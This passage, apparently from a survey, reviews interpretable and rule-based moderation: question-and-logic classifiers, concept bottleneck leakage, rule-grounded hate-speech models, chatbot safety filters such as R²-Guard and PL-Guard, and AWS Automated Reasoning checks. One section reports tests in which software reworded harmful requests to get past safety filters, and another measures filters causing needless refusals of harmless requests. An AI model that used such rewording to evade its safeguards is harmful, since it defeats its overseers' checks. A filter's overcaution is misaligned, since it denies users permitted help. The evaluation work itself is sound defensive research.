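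The baseline was a trained classifier built on the same underlying model. The researchers set both systems to a precision of 95% and compared recall, averaged over four underlying models:

| Test | Trained classifier | Questions and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 41% | 48% |
| Spam, with themes added after training | 11% | 34% |
| Hate speech | 79% | 86% |

The question system's advantage was largest when the policy changed, but it still missed two-thirds of the violations in that test, so themes added without retraining weren't necessarily enforced well. Staff can use theme-level results to find the weak points. For a newly added ban on selling human body parts, for instance, one version had a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.21.

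Mullick and colleagues also tested 116 posts that were hateful but didn't count as hate speech under the policy, because they didn't attack anyone for a protected trait. The trained classifier wrongly flagged 71% of them, and the question system wrongly flagged 40%, or about 46 posts. Von Cossel calls much the same confusion scope drift, and here it appeared even in a classifier trained on the policy's own labels. The question system made fewer of these errors because it asks about protected traits separately.

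The question system had one advantage in the comparison because it was trained on which theme each post violated, while the classifier was trained only on whether the post broke the policy. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the more detailed labels instead of the logic. Those labels take reviewers extra work, but they also make it possible to tell a user which part of the policy she broke.

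### When a language model writes the law

People write the logic in both of these systems. *Scalable, Context-Aware NLP Moderation for Child Safety* (Fillies, Mitsikas and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which language models do that too. It moderates a Discord chat room. When someone from a new region joins, one model lists the relevant laws there and another turns them into Prolog rules. A third model tags each message with categories from a fixed list, such as "incitement" or "extremist symbols", and a rule engine checks whether messages with those tags are illegal in that region.

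The rules can combine conditions. One generated rule for California makes an extremist symbol illegal only when it comes with a symbolic threat. Under most of the generated rules, however, a single tag is enough to make content illegal.

Fillies and colleagues tested the system on 158 posts from the same legal dataset, of which 24 were punishable and 134 were toxic but legal. They added 134 harmless messages from teenagers' chats. The system caught all 24 punishable posts, but its precision was 0.143. This is consistent with 168 flags on the 24 punishable posts, all 134 toxic but legal posts and about 10 harmless messages.

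A toxicity classifier with no legal rules could have produced the same result. Fillies and colleagues suggest that the models' training may make them less able to distinguish toxic speech from illegal speech, and they argue that a cautious system is appropriate for protecting children. The rules are another likely cause. Incitement under section 130(1) requires an attack, a protected target and a threat to the public peace, but a rule that treats a single tag as enough to make speech illegal omits most of these requirements.

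None of the generated rules contained a syntax error, but the engine will apply a legally wrong rule just as it would a correct one. This matters for users because the prototype deletes the flagged message and posts a notice naming the law it supposedly broke. If it did so for every flag in the test, 144 of the 168 notices would be wrong by the dataset's labels. The prototype also sends each new set of rules to the server's administrator, who could catch a missing condition only if she knows what the law requires.

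## Hate-speech models built on readable concepts and learned rules

An expert had to write the logic of Von Cossel's legal tree. Other researchers let a computer learn the logic from examples, but restrict it to forms that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the best-known case for this approach, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and others who make consequential decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start, instead of black boxes explained after the fact.

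### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin's main objection to explaining a black box is that the explanation can't be entirely faithful to the model. If it were, the operator could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user can't tell whether the explanation is wrong in her case.

An explanation can also predict a model's output well but give the wrong reason for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an approximation can use race even if COMPAS doesn't.

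Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin's alternative is a rule list that a program called CORELS learned from arrest data:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male:         predict arrest
else if age is 21-23 and 2-3 priors:     predict arrest
else if more than 3 priors:              predict arrest
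else:                                    predict no arrest
```

CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the resulting list of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, which may not be fair, but anyone can see the rule and object to it.

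### The disputed cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, though many researchers assume they are. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mattered more than the choice of algorithm. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, but interpretable models performed just as well.

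Her theoretical reason is also that a limited dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied that set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. The 35 toxicity classifiers that Gomez and colleagues trained belong to such a set, since they were about equally accurate but often disagreed. But all 35 were opaque, so they don't show that a readable toxicity classifier of the same accuracy exists.

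*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) uses statistical theory to show that requiring a model to be readable can lower or raise its accuracy. The requirement may exclude the most accurate model, but it can also prevent fitting to accidents in the training data. Rudin's later survey with colleagues, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), maintains that there is no general trade-off between readability and accuracy, but concedes that making a model very small almost always reduces accuracy somewhat. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which readable models were slightly less accurate than opaque ones.

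The most recent reply, Selbæk and Hammer's *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), favours black boxes. They tested both kinds of model on 13 datasets. Four types of black box had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. A predictor built only from the black boxes' SHAP explanations reached 0.895. They conclude that an accurate black box with explanations shows nearly as much as the readable model would have.

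That conclusion is weaker than it looks. The SHAP predictor reproduced only about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' own scores, and Rudin objects to exactly this kind of gap. The readable model was also limited, because a sum of separate curves can't express a condition such as "age 21–23 AND 2–3 priors". Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their results leave questions of auditability and contestability open.

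The loss in accuracy therefore seems small on this kind of data, though probably not zero. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black-box model should have to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. That would let outsiders judge whether the loss is acceptable in a particular case.

### From tables to text and images

All these comparisons used tables of data with columns that are already meaningful, such as age. Rudin makes her strongest claim only for such data. Some moderation decisions can use data of this kind, because a platform can record an account's age, its past removals and the number of reports against it. The text of a post is harder to work with because, although its words are readable, their meaning depends on context. For example, "break" means different things in "break her legs" and "lunch break".

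For images, Rudin points to prototype networks. During training, these networks pick out typical parts of the training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. They then classify a new photograph by adding up how closely its parts resemble those prototypes. Because the classification is computed from these matches, they aren't a post-hoc explanation. Prototype networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. However, they also learn what counts as a resemblance, so a viewer can see which parts were matched but not always why.

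Her argument against secrecy also applies only partly to content moderation. She argues that a system people can game was probably badly designed, since a good credit score should reward behaviour that makes someone creditworthy. But a spammer can let an account age for a day before using it and still send spam.

### Concepts first, then a label

A concept bottleneck tries to give text and images the meaningful columns they lack. It has two parts:

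c = g(x)

y = f(c)

The first part of a concept bottleneck model, g, scores the content x on each named concept. The second part, f, predicts the label y from those scores alone. Von Cossel's tree has the same structure, but an expert wrote f, which is usually learned in a concept bottleneck model.

Engineers can train g first and f afterwards, or train both together by minimising

label error + λ × concept error

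A person can also correct a concept and have f recompute the label. If g fails to detect that a post condemns the threat it quotes, a moderator can change "condemnation" from 0 to 1 and see whether the verdict changes. This makes the design attractive for appeals, provided f uses the concepts as their names suggest.

### The Speech Concept Bottleneck Model

Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, used adjectives as the concepts. With the help of social scientists, they compiled about 240, including "insulting", "sexist", "conciliatory" and "fact-based". For each adjective, they asked a small open language model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether it described the text. The score is the probability that the answer begins with "yes":

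score = P("Yes") + P("yes") + P("YES") + ...

The method reads the probability instead of sampling an answer, so the same text always gets the same score. A small neural network then turns the scores into a label. It has about 76,000 adjustable parameters, compared with roughly 560 million in XLM-RoBERTa-large, the strongest trained classifier in the comparison. Despite its size, the network is not a readable rule, because before the final step it multiplies each adjective's score by a weight that depends on all the other adjectives.

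The table gives macro-F1 on five public datasets. GPT-4o received five labelled examples of each class.

| Dataset | Task | Adjective model | XLM-RoBERTa-large | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermEval | Offensive German posts | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.854 |
| ELF22 | Open or disguised trolling | 0.693 | 0.680 | 0.651 |
| HS-CS | Hate, counter-speech or neither | 0.581 | 0.572 | 0.390 |
| CONAN | Seven types of reply to hate speech | 0.630 | 0.746 | 0.763 |
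| TSNH | Counter-speech or not | 0.739 | 0.781 | 0.642 |
| Average | | 0.685 | 0.713 | 0.660 |

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues' model trails XLM-RoBERTa-large by almost three points on average, so their claim that it achieves transparency "without any trade-off in performance" is too strong. Most of the loss comes from CONAN, where the model must distinguish replies that use facts, humour or questions, and adjectives may not capture those differences well. Its leads on ELF22 and HS-CS are about a point each, little more than the variation between training runs. Still, an average loss of three points is modest for a model whose only information about the text is 240 scores. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers suspect that its training data included GermEval.

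The explanations are less convincing than the accuracy. For each decision, the system lists the adjectives with the highest weighted scores, but doesn't show whether each one counted for or against the decision. The top ten for one comment labelled neutral included "condescending", "unfair" and "insulting". Another comment was a crude insult in reply to a vulgar remark about women's bodies. The system listed "sexist" and "gender discriminatory" for the insult, although those words described the original remark.

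Stan and colleagues found few studies with human participants in this field and, to their credit, ran a small one. Fifteen colleagues rated the top five adjectives for eight examples each. They judged 42% of the adjectives relevant, 30% possibly relevant and 28% irrelevant. The share judged relevant was 62% for replies that used facts but only 25% for replies in the form of a question. Participants judged whether an adjective suited the text, which is easier to see than whether it caused the decision.

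Two other experiments raise doubts about how much the names matter. In the first, GPT-4o wrote a new list of adjectives, which covered only 24% of the experts' list even when synonyms counted as matches. Macro-F1 hardly changed on GermEval (0.778 instead of 0.781) and fell by two points on TSNH. In the second, the researchers added a definition of each adjective to the prompt. The new scores correlated with the old ones at only about 0.6, yet macro-F1 on GermEval was again 0.778. Since the definitions changed the scores but hardly affected accuracy, the scores may be useful for reasons that have little to do with the adjectives' dictionary meanings. Nobody labelled the texts for each adjective, so we can't say which set of scores was more correct.

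Scrambling the scores of any one adjective made almost no difference to overall accuracy, except on GermEval, where scrambling "insulting" lowered accuracy by almost four points. This redundancy makes the model robust but is bad for appeals, because a user who proves that the "hostile" score was wrong may find that "aggressive", "hateful" and "abusive" still produce the same verdict.

### How a concept's score can hide the real reason

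Researchers call the underlying problem leakage. A concept's score leaks when it carries information that the concept's name doesn't describe.

Suppose a policy bans threats and slurs, but the bottleneck has only one concept, "threat". The training data contain 300 posts:

| Posts | Threat score | Threat, using a threshold of 0.5 | Breaks the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 threats | 0.90 | yes | yes |
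| 100 slurs without a threat | 0.20 | no | yes |
| 100 harmless posts | 0.10 | no | no |

The threat detector never makes a mistake at the 0.5 threshold. If f receives only yes or no, it can't separate the slurs from the harmless posts, so it gets at most 200 of the 300 right. If f receives the scores themselves, it can remove everything above 0.15 and get all 300 right. Someone who posted a slur would then learn that the system removed her post because of a threat score of 0.20, even though she had threatened nobody.

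*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits; c is the yes-or-no concept; and ĉ is the graded score. In the example, "yes" leaves no uncertainty and "no" leaves one bit, because half of the posts that get a "no" break the policy. With two-thirds of the posts getting a "no", the average uncertainty is 0.67 bits. The graded score removes all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.67 bits.

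Training g and f together can directly cause leakage, because a slightly higher threat score for slurs reduces the label error. But graded scores can leak even if nobody trains them to. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that such scores preserve some of the content's original structure, which f can learn to exploit.

Accuracy scores for the concepts and the final task don't reveal leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compared pairs of models that were about equally accurate on both, and found clearly more leakage in one than in the other. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that uses only the concepts least related to the label. If the model's scores for those concepts predict the label better than the correct concept labels do, the scores must contain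 information beyond the concepts themselves.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two further tests. The first shuffles the concept labels among the training examples and retrains the model. Shuffling makes the labels useless, so a model that still classifies well is getting its information some other way. The second replaces the model's concept scores with the correct values, which should help a model that uses the concepts as named. But in the example above, it would change 0.20 to 0 for every slur, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 67%.

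The design introduced in that paper, which models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage in either test. A "label-free" model, which learns its concepts without human labels for them, leaked strongly because its final classifier could predict the class from the graded scores. The adjective model also has graded scores and no human concept labels. Its language model stays fixed during training, so training can't add label information to the scores, but the small network can still use any that is already there. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

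The simplest fix is to pass only yes-or-no values to f. This removes the difference between 0.10 and 0.20, along with the accuracy it provided. The model g may still learn to label a slur as a threat, but that mistake is easier to catch because a reviewer can compare a "yes" with the post, whereas a score of 0.20 isn't clearly wrong. An operator can also add the missing concept, which would solve the problem entirely in the example.

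Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that researchers have been too quick to treat all leakage as harmful. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and in a test on bird photographs, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy when concepts were missing. He would accept some leakage as long as the model still gives the right label when a person supplies the correct concepts, and he proposes training models to meet this condition.

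This position is reasonable for identifying birds, where a hidden cue just makes the answer better, but less so for a moderation notice, because the user needs to know the actual ground for the decision. An operator that can't do without the extra information could feed it to f through a separate channel labeled "other evidence". Espinosa Zarlenga counts such side channels as leakage too, but they wouldn't lead the operator to tell a user that she had made a threat when she hadn't.

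### Rule By Example

In an earlier project, *Rule By Example*, Clarke, Hall and colleagues (2023) started from rules instead of concepts. They wanted to keep the readability of keyword rules while catching the many phrasings they miss. Their main list had 2,957 rules, each matching a slur or other hateful expression. They paired each rule with an exemplar, a hateful training text that the rule had correctly matched.

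The system compares a new post with exemplars in four steps:

1. It finds the rules that match the post and joins their exemplars into one text. If no rule matches, it picks exemplars at random.
2. One neural network, the rule encoder, turns the exemplars into a list of numbers.
3. A second network, the text encoder, does the same for the post.
4. The system measures how similar the two lists are, and treats the post as hateful if they are close enough.

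Training uses a contrastive loss:

loss = ½ × [Y × D² + (1 − Y) × max(m − D, 0)²]

D is the distance between the two lists, Y is 1 for a hateful post and 0 for a harmless one, and m is a chosen margin. A hateful post adds to the loss when it is far from the exemplars, so training pulls it closer, while a harmless post adds to the loss only when D is less than m, so training pushes it away. If m is 0.5 and D is 0.2, the loss is 0.02 for a hateful post and 0.045 for a harmless one. A harmless post that contains a listed word can therefore end up far from that word's exemplars.

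The table compares F1 scores, using the same list of rules throughout.

| Dataset | Rules alone | BERT | MPNet | Rule By Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.719 | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.837 |
| Jigsaw (Wikipedia comments) | 0.226 | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.604 |
| Contextual Abuse (Reddit) | 0.290 | 0.433 | 0.463 | 0.476 |

Rule By Example gained between 1.3 and 4.3 points over the two trained classifiers. Some of the gain over BERT comes from starting with MPNet, a better language model. When Clarke and colleagues built their system on BERT instead, it gained 3.9 points on the Wikipedia comments, 1.2 on the Reddit posts and nothing on HateXplain. Rule By Example also has two encoders, while each classifier has one. The improvement over MPNet came entirely from higher recall, at slightly lower precision.

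When the system flags a post, it finds the matching rules and nearest exemplars and shows them to the user, which the researchers call rule-grounding. This gives a reader something concrete to examine, but the system decides by the similarity score, not the rule. A post can match a rule and stay up, or be removed without matching any. Even if a user shows that the cited rule doesn't cover her post, the system might have made the same decision without that rule. When no rule matches, the result may even depend on which exemplars the system happened to draw. Discord's engine, by contrast, logs conditions that the software actually evaluated.

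### Recovering Reddit's unwritten rules

Readable models can also help people study decisions that others have already made. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) used them to work out what Reddit's moderators remove in practice, which often differs from what their written rules cover. They trained a separate model for each of 97 communities on comments from 2016 and 2017 that moderators had either removed or left up.

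The model splits each comment into two parts, scores each part independently, and adds the scores. For example, it might split "You asked a stupid question" into "stupid" and "You asked a … question". Because the model learns to score fragments during training, it can later score a short expression by itself. The researchers ran a shared vocabulary of expressions through the models for 60 communities to produce a table showing how strongly each expression predicts removal in each community.

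The two-part model had an average F1 of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 of an ordinary BERT classifier. But the two-part model is a neural network that sees the whole comment. When it judged comments three words at a time, which is closer to what the tables contain, its F1 fell to 0.69. The tables therefore capture much of what the moderators did, but far from all of it.

ChatGPT scored 0.70 when given only the community's name and 0.68 when also given the official rules. In r/fantasyfootball, the rules raised its F1 from 0.32 to 0.48, but BERT, trained on past removals, reached 0.82. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since then, but even a better model can't learn moderators' unwritten criteria from the written rules.

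Some entries in the tables make sense once one knows the community. "Should I use" predicts removal in r/fantasyfootball, which bans threads about a user's own team. "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics, where users accused one another of being Russian spies. More surprisingly, the names of games and companies had high scores in r/Games. The researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, which no written rule obviously forbids.

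The word "mod", short for moderator, scored from 0.18 to 0.99 across communities, and above 0.9 in 12 of them. To test whether the models flagged complaints about moderators or just the word, Kim and colleagues generated 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them. Sixteen of the 60 models flagged all 50. The researchers also found that in 16% of communities, moderators had removed more than 90% of the real comments containing "mod".

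That figure probably exaggerates how strict the moderators were. The dataset contained equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, whereas moderators normally remove about 5%. If the researchers calculated the rate on the balanced data, as they seem to have done, the correction used for Perspective's scores lowers it from 90% to about 32%. This is still more than six times the normal rate, but it means that most comments mentioning moderators stayed up. A classifier trained on these decisions and used to remove comments automatically could therefore remove far more comments than the moderators did.

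The tables also show that communities differ in which kinds of rudeness they tolerate. Direct insults to someone's intelligence had an average score of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for intrusive advice, such as telling people how to live. One community was unusually tolerant of such advice, perhaps because its purpose is to give advice. A single toxicity threshold for all of Reddit would not account for that difference.

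### Unfamiliar kinds of text

Readable features may also keep working when the type of text changes. Solopova (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Using Transparent Solutions and Linguistic Expertise*, compared a multilingual BERT model with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, at detecting pro-Kremlin propaganda in five languages. The support vector machine used grammatical and stylistic features, and she could inspect the weight of each one. BERT had the higher F1, at up to 93% compared with 89%. But when she trained both on news articles and tested them on Telegram posts, the support vector machine did slightly better.

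A likely reason is that BERT had learned shortcuts. It tended to classify a text by the news source it mentioned, so it could mistake an article debunking propaganda for propaganda. Style may carry over between genres better than outlet names do. The evidence is thin, because Solopova gives no figures for the Telegram test, which concerned propaganda and not hate speech. Newer language models may also cope better with a change of genre. BERT did handle one kind of change, since both of Solopova's models did well on texts from the following year.

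In related work on a Telegram channel of Donald Trump's followers, she and her co-authors compared how well word lists and trained models found harmful language. Both did very badly when the hostility was only implied, but they never misclassified the same sentence. If that held on other platforms, an operator could find more implied hostility by running both and sending anything either one flags to a moderator, who would also have to review the false alarms from both.

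## Chatbot safety filters that add logical rules to risk scores

Many chatbot operators run a safety filter alongside the chatbot. The filter checks the user's request, the chatbot's answer or both, and the operator blocks or rewrites whatever the filter flags as unsafe. Filters such as LlamaGuard, a language model trained to detect unsafe content, are end-to-end classifiers. Some return a separate score for each kind of risk and treat the categories as unrelated, so a request that scores 0.45 on each of three overlapping risks can pass when the threshold is 0.5.

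*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) adds a rule layer that works directly on the risk scores, without first converting them to yes-or-no answers. Each rule has a weight, and breaking a rule makes a conclusion less likely but not impossible.

### How a weighted rule works

R²-Guard takes its scores from existing filters, including LlamaGuard, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. One score is for "unsafe" in general and the rest are for categories such as self-harm. Kang and Li use 52 rules. Thirty-five are direct rules that link a category to the verdict, such as "self-harm implies unsafe". The other 17 are indirect rules that link categories to each other, such as "self-harm instructions imply self-harm".

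The system considers every combination of yes and no for the categories and the verdict, and gives each combination a value:

value = probability according to the models × e^(sum of the weights of the rules it obeys)

P(unsafe) = total value of the unsafe combinations / total value of all combinations

Suppose the filter uses only the two rules quoted above, each with a weight of 1.1. Since e^1.1 is about 3, each rule that a combination satisfies roughly triples its value. Suppose also that the models return 0.70 for self-harm instructions, 0.40 for self-harm and 0.48 for unsafe.

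| Instructions | Self-harm | Unsafe | Probability from models | Rules obeyed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.094 | 2 | 0.842 |
| no | no | yes | 0.086 | 2 | 0.778 |
| no | yes | no | 0.062 | 1 | 0.187 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.058 | 2 | 0.518 |
| yes | no | no | 0.218 | 1 | 0.655 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.202 | 1 | 0.605 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.146 | 1 | 0.437 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.134 | 2 | 1.210 |

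The unsafe rows add up to 3.11 and all the rows to 5.23, so the final probability is 0.59. The rules have raised it from 0.48, which is enough to cross a threshold of 0.5.

One missed feature is less likely to change the decision with weighted rules than in von Cossel's tree. If the self-harm model had wrongly scored this request at 0.10, the final probability would still have been 0.51.

Kang and Li learn the rules' weights from labelled examples or, if they have none, from randomly generated scores. Both methods worked better than giving every rule a weight of 1. An operator can also add a category by supplying a model and some rules for it, without retraining the rest. The main computational problem is the number of combinations, which exceeds a million with only 20 categories. Kang and Li therefore group related categories and reason within each group, which cut reasoning time by 94%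 in their tests.

### What the rules add

Kang and Li compared R²-Guard with eleven other filters on six sets of safe and unsafe texts. Their measure, AUPRC, summarises precision across all levels of recall, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The table gives averages over the six sets.

| Filter | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.641 |
| LlamaGuard | 0.772 |
| Highest score from R²-Guard's own models | 0.833 |
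| The same models with direct rules | 0.841 |
| The same models with direct and indirect rules | 0.882 |

The fairest comparison for R²-Guard is with the highest score from the same models, which it beats by about five points. Nearly all of that gain depends on the indirect rules. But almost half of the gain comes from TwinSafety, a test set that Kang and Li built. On the other five sets, the average gain is about three points.

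It is also unclear how much of the gain requires logical rules. Taking the highest score is a crude way to combine models, and none of the eleven baselines is a small classifier trained to combine the same scores. Such a classifier might learn many of the same connections between categories.

Using a better model may improve a filter more than writing better rules. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that the first LlamaGuard, one of the models behind R²-Guard, had an average F1 of 0.13 on a test set built around the EU's AI Act, while LlamaGuard's successor had 0.48. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu et al. (2025) trained a filter to reason in words before giving a verdict, with no separate rule layer. The filter's average F1 across 13 tests was 21 points above that of LlamaGuard 3. Kang and Li used different tests, so these gains aren't directly comparable with theirs, but an operator should probably try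 a newer model before writing rules for an old one.

### Reworded requests

Kang and Li also tested harmful requests that software had altered to get past filters. R²-Guard caught an average of 99% across six kinds of alteration, while using only the highest score from the same models caught 75%. Kang and Li suggest that evading the filter is harder when the category scores must also fit the rules.

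The result was much weaker when the software reworded the requests throughout. In an earlier version of the paper, Kang and Li (2024) report an average detection rate of just under half for these requests, only slightly better than taking the highest score. They point out that rewording had made some requests less harmful, so not every miss was a mistake. But the rule layer can only use the scores it receives, so if new wording lowers all three scores in the example to 0.10, the rules return 0.11.

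The test contained only harmful requests, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the test didn't measure how many harmless requests R²-Guard would block at the same threshold. A direct rule with a positive weight can only raise the probability of "unsafe", so some of R²-Guard's apparent robustness may be strictness. However, its higher AUPRC shows that it also separates safe from unsafe texts better.

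### When a reason becomes a sum

Weights make a decision harder to explain. Suppose the general model and five category models all return 0.40, and five direct rules with a weight of 1.1 link the categories to the verdict. The final probability is 0.76, even though each category was more likely absent than present. An operator couldn't truthfully tell the user that she had asked about any particular category.

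How much a rule affects the result depends on the other rules. In the two-rule example, removing the rule about instructions lowers the probability from 0.59 to 0.56, but removing it would change nothing if the other rule weren't there. Appeals face the same problem as with the overlapping adjectives in the concept model, since correcting the self-harm score to 0.10 still leaves the probability at 0.51.

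LiveEvents, an early moderator that combined a neural network with probabilistic rules, had a simpler version of this problem. In *Visualizing Logic Explanations for Social Media Moderation*, Roig Vilamala, Braines and colleagues (2023) designed it to suggest when Reddit should quarantine a community, which keeps people from viewing its content by accident. A hate-speech model scores each comment. Rules written in ProbLog, a probabilistic version of Prolog, then combine the scores, and the system acts when the result is above 90%.

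One raw explanation from Roig Vilamala and colleagues' system gives two grounds for quarantining a community. The first is that comments 0 and 2 are hateful, and the second is that comments 1 and 2 are hateful and comment 0 is not. The "not" only prevents double counting, though it makes a harmless comment appear to count against the community. If each comment has a 0.9 chance of being hateful, the chance that both comments in a pair are hateful is 0.81, and adding the two pairs would give an impossible 1.62. With the "not", the second ground adds only 0.081, for a total of 0.891. The researchers remove the "not" before showing the explanation to moderators. Their display also exposed a fault in the hate-speech model, which seemed to flag any comment containing the word "gang". The paper is a demonstration and gives no accuracy figures.

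*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses ProbLog, but each decision still has a reason that can be stated, because the filter acts on the strongest single rule. Many weak rules therefore can't add up to a high score. A language model gives a probability for each of 16 features, and a rule that joins features with AND multiplies their probabilities. For example, a chatbot refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model returned 0.867 for "the chatbot refused" and 0.621 for "the context is harmless", which multiply to about 0.54. This exceeded the threshold of 0.5, so the filter recommended answering.

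Multiplication has its own drawback, since two features at 0.70 give only 0.49. It also helps little when the model confidently misses a feature. When a user asked how to get another person's official record, the model returned 0.060 for a harmful request and 0.107 for a harmful answer, so the rule returned 0.006. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that the logic worked and the features failed to capture the privacy risk, though they concede that the chatbot's answer was arguably safe. The record of the decision at least suggests adding features for third-party records and authorisation.

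The filter was tested on 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests, with Phi-3, a fairly old model, as the chatbot. Another language model judged the final answers.

| Method | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44 | 5 |
| Policy added to the chatbot's prompt | 0 | 83 |
| Language model as judge | 12 | 13 |
| PL-Guard | 1 | 36 |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers but caused 23 more needless refusals. That trade-off may be worthwhile where harmful answers are dangerous, but these results don't show that the rules made the filter more accurate overall.

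Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, object to weighted and probabilistic rules for a different reason. Such rules can't easily count events or choose the next question based on the last answer, and real policies often require both. For example, "transfer the customer to a person after two complaints" requires counting complaints. Their system turns a policy into narrow questions, which small models answer, and ordinary code that combines the answers. It had the highest average accuracy across four tasks, and its verdicts changed much less between runs than those of large reasoning models.

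### Proofs about a chatbot's answer

Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), use strict logic without weights to test whether a chatbot's answer follows from a written policy, such as an airline's refund terms. Other filters handle harmful content.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how the service works. A language model first translates the policy into variables and logical rules, which staff can edit. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into a premise and a conclusion. A solver, a program that works out what a set of formulas implies, then checks the conclusion. The answer is "valid" if the rules and premise guarantee the conclusion, "invalid" if they rule it out, and "satisfiable" if they allow it to be either true or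 false.

In one example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says she can't afford it. The ordinary senior price is $35.75, but visitors can pay partly with credits bought at a discount. Using the credits reduces the senior discount but still lowers the total to $35.34. The solver returned "satisfiable" and gave one scenario in which she could enter and one in which she couldn't. Two Claude models from 2025 wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer. Anyone can check the two scenarios with a calculator, so they are a much better basis for challenging a decision than a score of 0.59.

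The service only returns its finding. The operator's software then decides whether to send the answer, revise it or ask the user for more information.

### Why a proof can't correct a translation

In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct answers, a figure it repeated in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). An and colleagues ran 563 questions and answers through the service three times each, using automatically translated policies that nobody had corrected, and their test shows that the figure omits much about the service's performance.

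| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation and a solver | 317 | 27 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Three matching translations and a solver | 169 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Three language-model judges in agreement | 366 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.32 |

The paper's 99% figure is for what it calls soundness, the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A service that never approved anything would score 100%. With three matching translations, ordinary accuracy was 42%, because the service did not approve 962 of 1,131 correct answers. An and colleagues defend this trade-off for regulated industries, where a wrong approval can be far worse than sending a case to a person. That is reasonable, but the precision of the approvals was only two points higher than with the three judges.

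These figures measure translation indirectly. A sound solver doesn't make logical mistakes, so unless the test's labels were wrong, the ten wrong approvals came from mistranslating the policy or the answer. Direct tests of translation can look much better. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports 96.4% and 100% accuracy in translating two test sets of sentences into a logic for sequences of events. But the researchers had removed about 48% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, and missing vocabulary was their system's main limitation on driving law.

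The solver can't catch a mistranslation because it never receives the original sentence. Suppose an airline refunds passengers whose flights are delayed by at least five hours and who decide not to travel, but the translation drops the second condition. If the chatbot promises a refund to someone who took the delayed flight, the solver will correctly prove that the promise follows from the translated rule. Having three models translate the answer doesn't help, because the solver checks all three translations against the same faulty policy. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which applies formal proofs to the actions of AI agents, likewise limits its guarantees to the formal specification and trusted inputs.

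A missing variable can do the same damage. In *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, AWS gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The service may mark his claim as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

People can correct the translated policy before it is used. An and colleagues tried this with Ryanair's refund policy, in which a general rule denied refunds to passengers who missed a flight that operated. The automatic translation did not exempt passengers who were denied boarding, so the service labeled a correct answer about them "impossible". It also displayed the two conflicting rules, which showed the reviewer what to fix. After several hours of corrections, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44 possible. The test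 had only 62 items, and the reviewers had already used some of them to make corrections.

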